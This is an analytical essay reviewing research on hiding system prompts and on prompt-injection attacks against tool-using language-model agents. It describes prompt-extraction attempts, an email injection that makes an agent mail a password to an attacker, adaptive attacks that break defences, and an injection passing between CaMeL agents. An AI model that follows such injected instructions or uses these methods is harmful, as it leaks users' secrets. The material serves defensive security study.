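Concealment takes far fewer resources but offers weaker guarantees. Companies often customise a language model with a system prompt, hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Users have extracted thousands of these prompts, and attempts to prevent this have failed. In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024), Pape, Mavali and colleagues, including Eisenhofer, accept that the prompt may leak and try to make it useless to whoever obtains it.

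A language model turns each word or word fragment into a vector using a lookup table. It can also process vectors that are not in the table and correspond to no word. The method starts with random vectors $\hat{s}_{\text{obf}}$ and adjusts them until the model answers a set $\mathcal{U}$ of sample questions almost as it would with the original prompt $\hat{s}$:

$$\min_{\hat{s}_{\text{obf}}} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \ell(\hat{s}, \hat{s}_{\text{obf}}, u),$$

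where $\ell$ measures how far the two answers to question $u$ differ. The team first tried a version limited to real word fragments, but it gave too much away. "Reply with a pirate accent" became gibberish that included the words "Speak pirate tone".

They then attacked the vector version in three ways. In the first, an outsider who could only send messages tried 105 requests designed to extract a prompt. On average, 2.5 to 18 of these revealed an ordinary prompt in full, depending on the prompt, but none revealed a hidden one. In the second, an attacker had stolen the vectors and knew the model. Looking up the nearest word for each vector produced mostly nonsense, with an occasional relevant word. In the third, the same attacker searched for readable text that would produce the same behaviour as the vectors. For one prompt, the result included "Write English in pirate accents", which is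 very close to the secret instruction. Pape and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic because the vectors are hard to steal, and they acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a prompt free of meaningful information.

The test with 105 requests is weaker evidence than it looks. The requests came from earlier research on ordinary prompts, so the attack was not adaptive. The automatic scoring checked for the original wording, which a model with a hidden prompt never receives, although the team also reviewed the answers by hand. Some instructions are also obvious from the model's behaviour. For example, when asked to repeat the conversation, the model with the hidden prompt did not state its instructions, but it answered in pirate dialect.

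An attacker who wants to copy the behaviour may not need the prompt. For comparison, the team trained a small add-on for the model on answers generated with the original prompt, and the add-on imitated the prompt's effect about as well as the hidden vectors did. An outsider who collected enough answers could try the same.

### Which model the result applies to

All the prompt experiments used one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, stored at a reduced precision of four bits per parameter. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) showed that such details can decide the outcome of a security test. Its 15 authors, again including Eisenhofer, examined 72 papers on language models and security that eight leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine pitfalls, such as test data leaking into the training data, inputs too long for the model, and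 unchecked labels from a language model. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found in them.

The finding about every paper is less serious than it sounds, because the most common pitfall, an unclear model version, does not make a result wrong. It affected 53 papers fully and nine partly. The reviewers also counted some pitfalls as likely without direct evidence. They suspected data leakage in many papers, but when they probed seven models for traces of a well-known collection of software flaws, they found none.

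Security claims can depend heavily on which version of a model was tested, but none of the papers that left the version unclear discussed this problem. Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key, told them to protect it, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% on another. A researcher who tested the weaker version without a defence and the stronger version with one could report a 71% drop in successful attacks, even if the defence did nothing.

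Numerical precision had a similar effect. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the success rate was 21.18% without any reduction in precision, 10.04% at eight bits, 16.87% at four and 32.33% at two. For a four-bit version of the programming model CodeLlama, it was 15.49% when the model came from one source and 58.16% when it came from another.

The other pitfall with serious consequences for security is drawing conclusions about one model from tests on another. It affected 34 of the 72 papers. Researchers often test small open models because they can inspect them and run them cheaply, then write as if the results held for large commercial ones. Using a stand-in is a mistake only when researchers don't go on to test the actual target. The black-box attack on reviewer assignment relied on substitute models, but the researchers then tried it on the actual target.

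Evertz and colleagues recommend that researchers report a model's exact version, precision and date of access, and limit their claims to the models they tested. By this standard, the results on hidden prompts apply only to Llama 3.1 8B at four-bit precision. The abstract's broader claim, that the method effectively protects system prompts, would need tests on other models.

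## Language-model agents and the relation to AI safety

An agent is a language model that works in a loop and can call tools such as email or file storage, whereas the model in the prompt-hiding experiments could only answer its user. A successful attack on an agent can therefore do more than produce a bad answer. The main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) studies how easily such attacks make agents give away secrets. Eisenhofer is one of its four authors, and CISPA lists the revised version among his conference papers for 2026.

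### Why prompt injection works

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of text, including the developer's system prompt, the user's request and the contents of any email or file the agent opens. Special markers separate these parts, and training encourages the model to give the system prompt priority, but nothing enforces this. Unlike an ordinary email program, which only displays a message, the model processes the message through the same channel as its instructions, so a sentence in an email can work as a command.

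Without tools, prompt injection is often hard to carry out and usually leads only to a bad answer for the user. Tools let an attacker reach the model, because anyone can send an email that the agent will later read. They also let the attacker extract data, since the agent can send messages, change files or publish text.

Evertz and colleagues tested an attack on an agent connected to Google Mail and Google Drive. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, instructions hidden in that email cause the agent to look up a file in Google Drive and email the password in it to the attacker. The attack worked in 198 of 200 attempts across two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. In the two failed attempts, the agent used a tool incorrectly.

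### Measuring leaks with a planted secret

Whether a piece of information is sensitive depends on the situation. A social security number belongs on a tax return but not in an order from an online shop. To avoid having to judge such cases, the researchers planted a secret string $s$ in one of the agent's tools and told the agent never to reveal it. They write the whole interaction as a transcript

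$$\tau_n = (x^{sys}, x^{usr}, a_1, \dots, a_n),$$

which contains the system prompt, the user's request and everything the agent does afterwards. A leak occurs if

$$\exists\, a_i \in \tau_n : s \subseteq a_i,$$

meaning that $s$ appears in one of the agent's messages, provided the attacker can see that message. The condition matters because the formula alone would also count a step in which the agent merely reads the secret from a file.

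The researchers call this a conservative lower bound, since an agent that cannot protect a fixed, clearly labelled string is unlikely to protect information it must first recognise as sensitive. The test also misses disclosures that do not match the secret exactly, such as when the secret is 1337 and the agent writes "thirteen thirty-seven".

However, real attacks could succeed less often than the measured rates. The attacker learned what to ask for from the same label the agent used to learn what to protect. The researchers also excluded the roughly 10% of attempts in which a tool returned an error, although a real attacker would have failed in those cases.

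### Ten agents and 14 kinds of attack

The team built ten agents from six open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Six agents relied on instructions in the prompt to call tools, while the other four used versions of the models that their developers had trained to call tools. The agents worked with simulated email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage. The researchers tested 20 tool combinations, which differed in where the secret and the attacker's text were placed, and made 100 attempts on each. They divided the attempts among 14 known kinds of attack, such as encoding the instructions, translating them or splitting them into harmless-looking parts.

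Every agent sometimes leaked the secret. When the researchers simply asked for it, most models revealed it in 1% to 7% of attempts, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama in 39%. The attacks raised these rates by a factor of 1.3 to 8. Training for tool use generally reduced leaks a little. Larger models tended to leak more, partly because the smallest ones often failed to operate the tools.

Five defences reduced the attacks' success by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.7. Two of them marked untrusted text with tags or random characters, and the other three tried to detect malicious input before it reached the model. The large Llama model still leaked in 24.35% of attempts. But this figure averages all five defences, with 20 attempts for each, so one may have worked much better than the rest.

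The researchers ran two further experiments to find the cause. In one, the models had no tools and the secret was in the system prompt. In the other, each model had a single tool that contained the secret. The leak rate rose from 14.6% without tools to 20.3% with one for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and from 22.4% to 63.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. But the researchers had also moved the secret out of the system prompt, rewritten the attacks, and switched to versions of the models trained for tool use. The large model's increase is hard to dismiss, but the small model's could have other causes.

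The paper's experiments do not support the stronger claim in its introduction that tools amplify the risk "even in the absence of an attacker". Every run with a single tool was an attack. The researchers asked harmless questions only of the models without tools, and those questions caused no leaks.

### Newer models and attackers who adapt

All six models date from 2024, and the team ran them at four-bit precision. The paper reports these details, as *Chasing Shadows* recommends, but it generalizes far beyond the six models tested when it concludes that agents as currently designed "cannot be safely deployed" where they have access to sensitive information.

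Later results for commercial models are better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers also published 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models, which is another reason not to generalise from open models to closed ones.

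Low rates can also reflect weak attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 16 agents search for injections. The agents saw how the target responded, shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. They always tried to make the target take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a task about booking a tutor. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt by the strongest attacker.

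| Target model | First 150 attempts | Full search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

When weaker Gemini models ran the search, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario. Its resistance therefore depends on how capable the attacker's model is, and a good result can become outdated even if the target does not change.

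In some respects, these tests made attacks easier than they would be in normal use. Google's models ran without their usual surrounding defences, and a harmless goal gives the target model less reason for suspicion. In a separate test with those defences switched on, a weaker attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts. That test used different scenarios and fewer attempts, so comparing the results does not show how much the defences contributed.

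Defences also look much weaker when the attacker adapts to them, as the attacker in *Dompteur* did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%, although most had originally been reported to hold attacks near zero. One of the 12, Spotlighting, marks parts of the text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted material, much like the tags in *Whispers in the Machine*. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%. On a small Qwen model, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks raised the average success rate across defences from 21.7% to 41.8%. Evertz and colleagues adapted existing attacks to their agents but did not design any to defeat a particular defence, so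 the modest protection they measured is probably an overestimate.

### Limiting what an injection can do

In March 2026, Eisenhofer told Theobald, "We are not able to make these models 100 percent reliable." He concluded that defences should limit the damage a successful attack can do. The simplest way is to put a check outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with an adaptive attacker, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Developers have to specify what such a filter looks for, which is easier with a planted secret than with a confidential conversation.

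CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, restricts the agent's actions instead. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain how it works. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted material, and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call and under what conditions. A second model reads the emails and web pages but cannot call tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and can block a call that breaks a rule, such as one that would send private data to an unauthorised person.

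If a user asked for a summary of an email, the program would fetch the message and pass it to the second model to summarise. Instructions hidden in the email could distort the summary, but however persuasive they were, they could not make the agent open Google Drive, because the program contains no such step.

The guarantee covers a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it can fail when several work together. In their example, a coordinating agent asks a database agent for information on job applicants and tells a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. All three use CaMeL. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database, and it ends up in the summary. The coordinator includes the summary in its order to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treats the whole order as trusted, so it also follows the hidden instruction and emails the data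 to an outsider.

To prevent this, the researchers send orders and untrusted data between agents separately. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separated channels. The example shows that an attack can still work when the measured success rate is as low as 0.2%. It also fits Eisenhofer's general thesis, since the system failed even though each agent worked as designed.

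CaMeL also makes agents less flexible. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that such designs cannot handle tasks whose steps must depend on untrusted data. An example is a request to do whatever a colleague asks for in an email. The problem is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do in many possible situations. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could still influence which part of the plan it followed, for instance with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice.

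### The forecast of a wave of attacks

Eisenhofer also told Theobald that he expected "a real wave of attacks" when developers build models deeply into everyday software and connect them to other programs. He gave no date or number, so the forecast would be hard to refute, and attacks on AI systems had already begun when he made it. *Whispers in the Machine* mentions a malicious email that could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal personal information, and flaws in ChatGPT's connection to Google Drive. Security researchers reported both, so these cases show that such attacks are possible but not that criminals were using them.

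Attackers have written malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, a popular agent that runs on the user's own computer and accepts add-ons from strangers. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of them in February 2026, a month before the interview. By May, OpenClaw also had more than 100 publicly recorded security flaws, five of them critical, since its release the previous November. These figures support Eisenhofer's concern about deep integration, but they don't measure how many users were harmed, and the add-ons came before his forecast.

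Confirming the forecast would require showing that successful attacks on AI systems rose after March 2026. Attacks that criminals carry out with the help of AI, such as using a language model to break into an ordinary database, don't count, because Eisenhofer was talking about attacks on systems that contain models.

### Safety with and without an attacker

AI safety researchers share several of these concerns. They too look for the worst a system might do rather than its average behaviour, doubt that training alone makes a model safe, and favour giving agents few permissions. The main difference is that Eisenhofer's work usually assumes an outside attacker, while alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, also study models that misbehave without being manipulated.

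A working group at a November 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, drew a related distinction between safety and security. According to the seminar's report, *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, edited by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, safety concerns whether a model refuses to help with dangerous things, and security concerns whether someone can hijack it to leak or delete information. Eisenhofer did not take part in the seminar, but his frequent co-authors Rieck and Lea Schönherr did.

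A model may refuse injected instructions that look harmful but still follow those that look harmless, so good behaviour does not guarantee security. This is partly why Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals for their attacks. An attacker could combine harmless-looking instructions to cause harm. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine tasks that together amount to ransomware.

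How well a security measure carries over to alignment depends on which parts of the system it trusts. CaMeL protects the planning model from outside text but relies on that model to write a program without harmful steps. A misaligned planning model could include one, and only the rules on individual tool calls might stop it. Pirch and colleagues are more cautious. They compare an agent to an operating system and treat the language model as an untrusted user, whose every action the surrounding software has to check. Those checks apply whether a harmful action comes from an injected instruction, a mistake or the model's own aims. None of the four agents they tested kept trusted and untrusted data apart, and all four ran their file-access checks at the same privilege level as the code that processes input.

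Eisenhofer has also worked on a failure that needs no attacker. *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (2022), which dblp lists among his papers, studies voice assistants that start listening when nobody has said the wake word. This is a recognition error and doesn't involve the system having a goal of its own, so it is closer to an ordinary reliability problem than to misalignment. Limiting the damage would help here too, since a speaker that needed confirmation before sending audio over the internet would reveal less after a false start.

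Eisenhofer does not mention catastrophic risk or AI policy in the interview, and none of his publication titles on dblp up to February 2026 concerns either subject. His technical work gives no basis for attributing a position on either to him.
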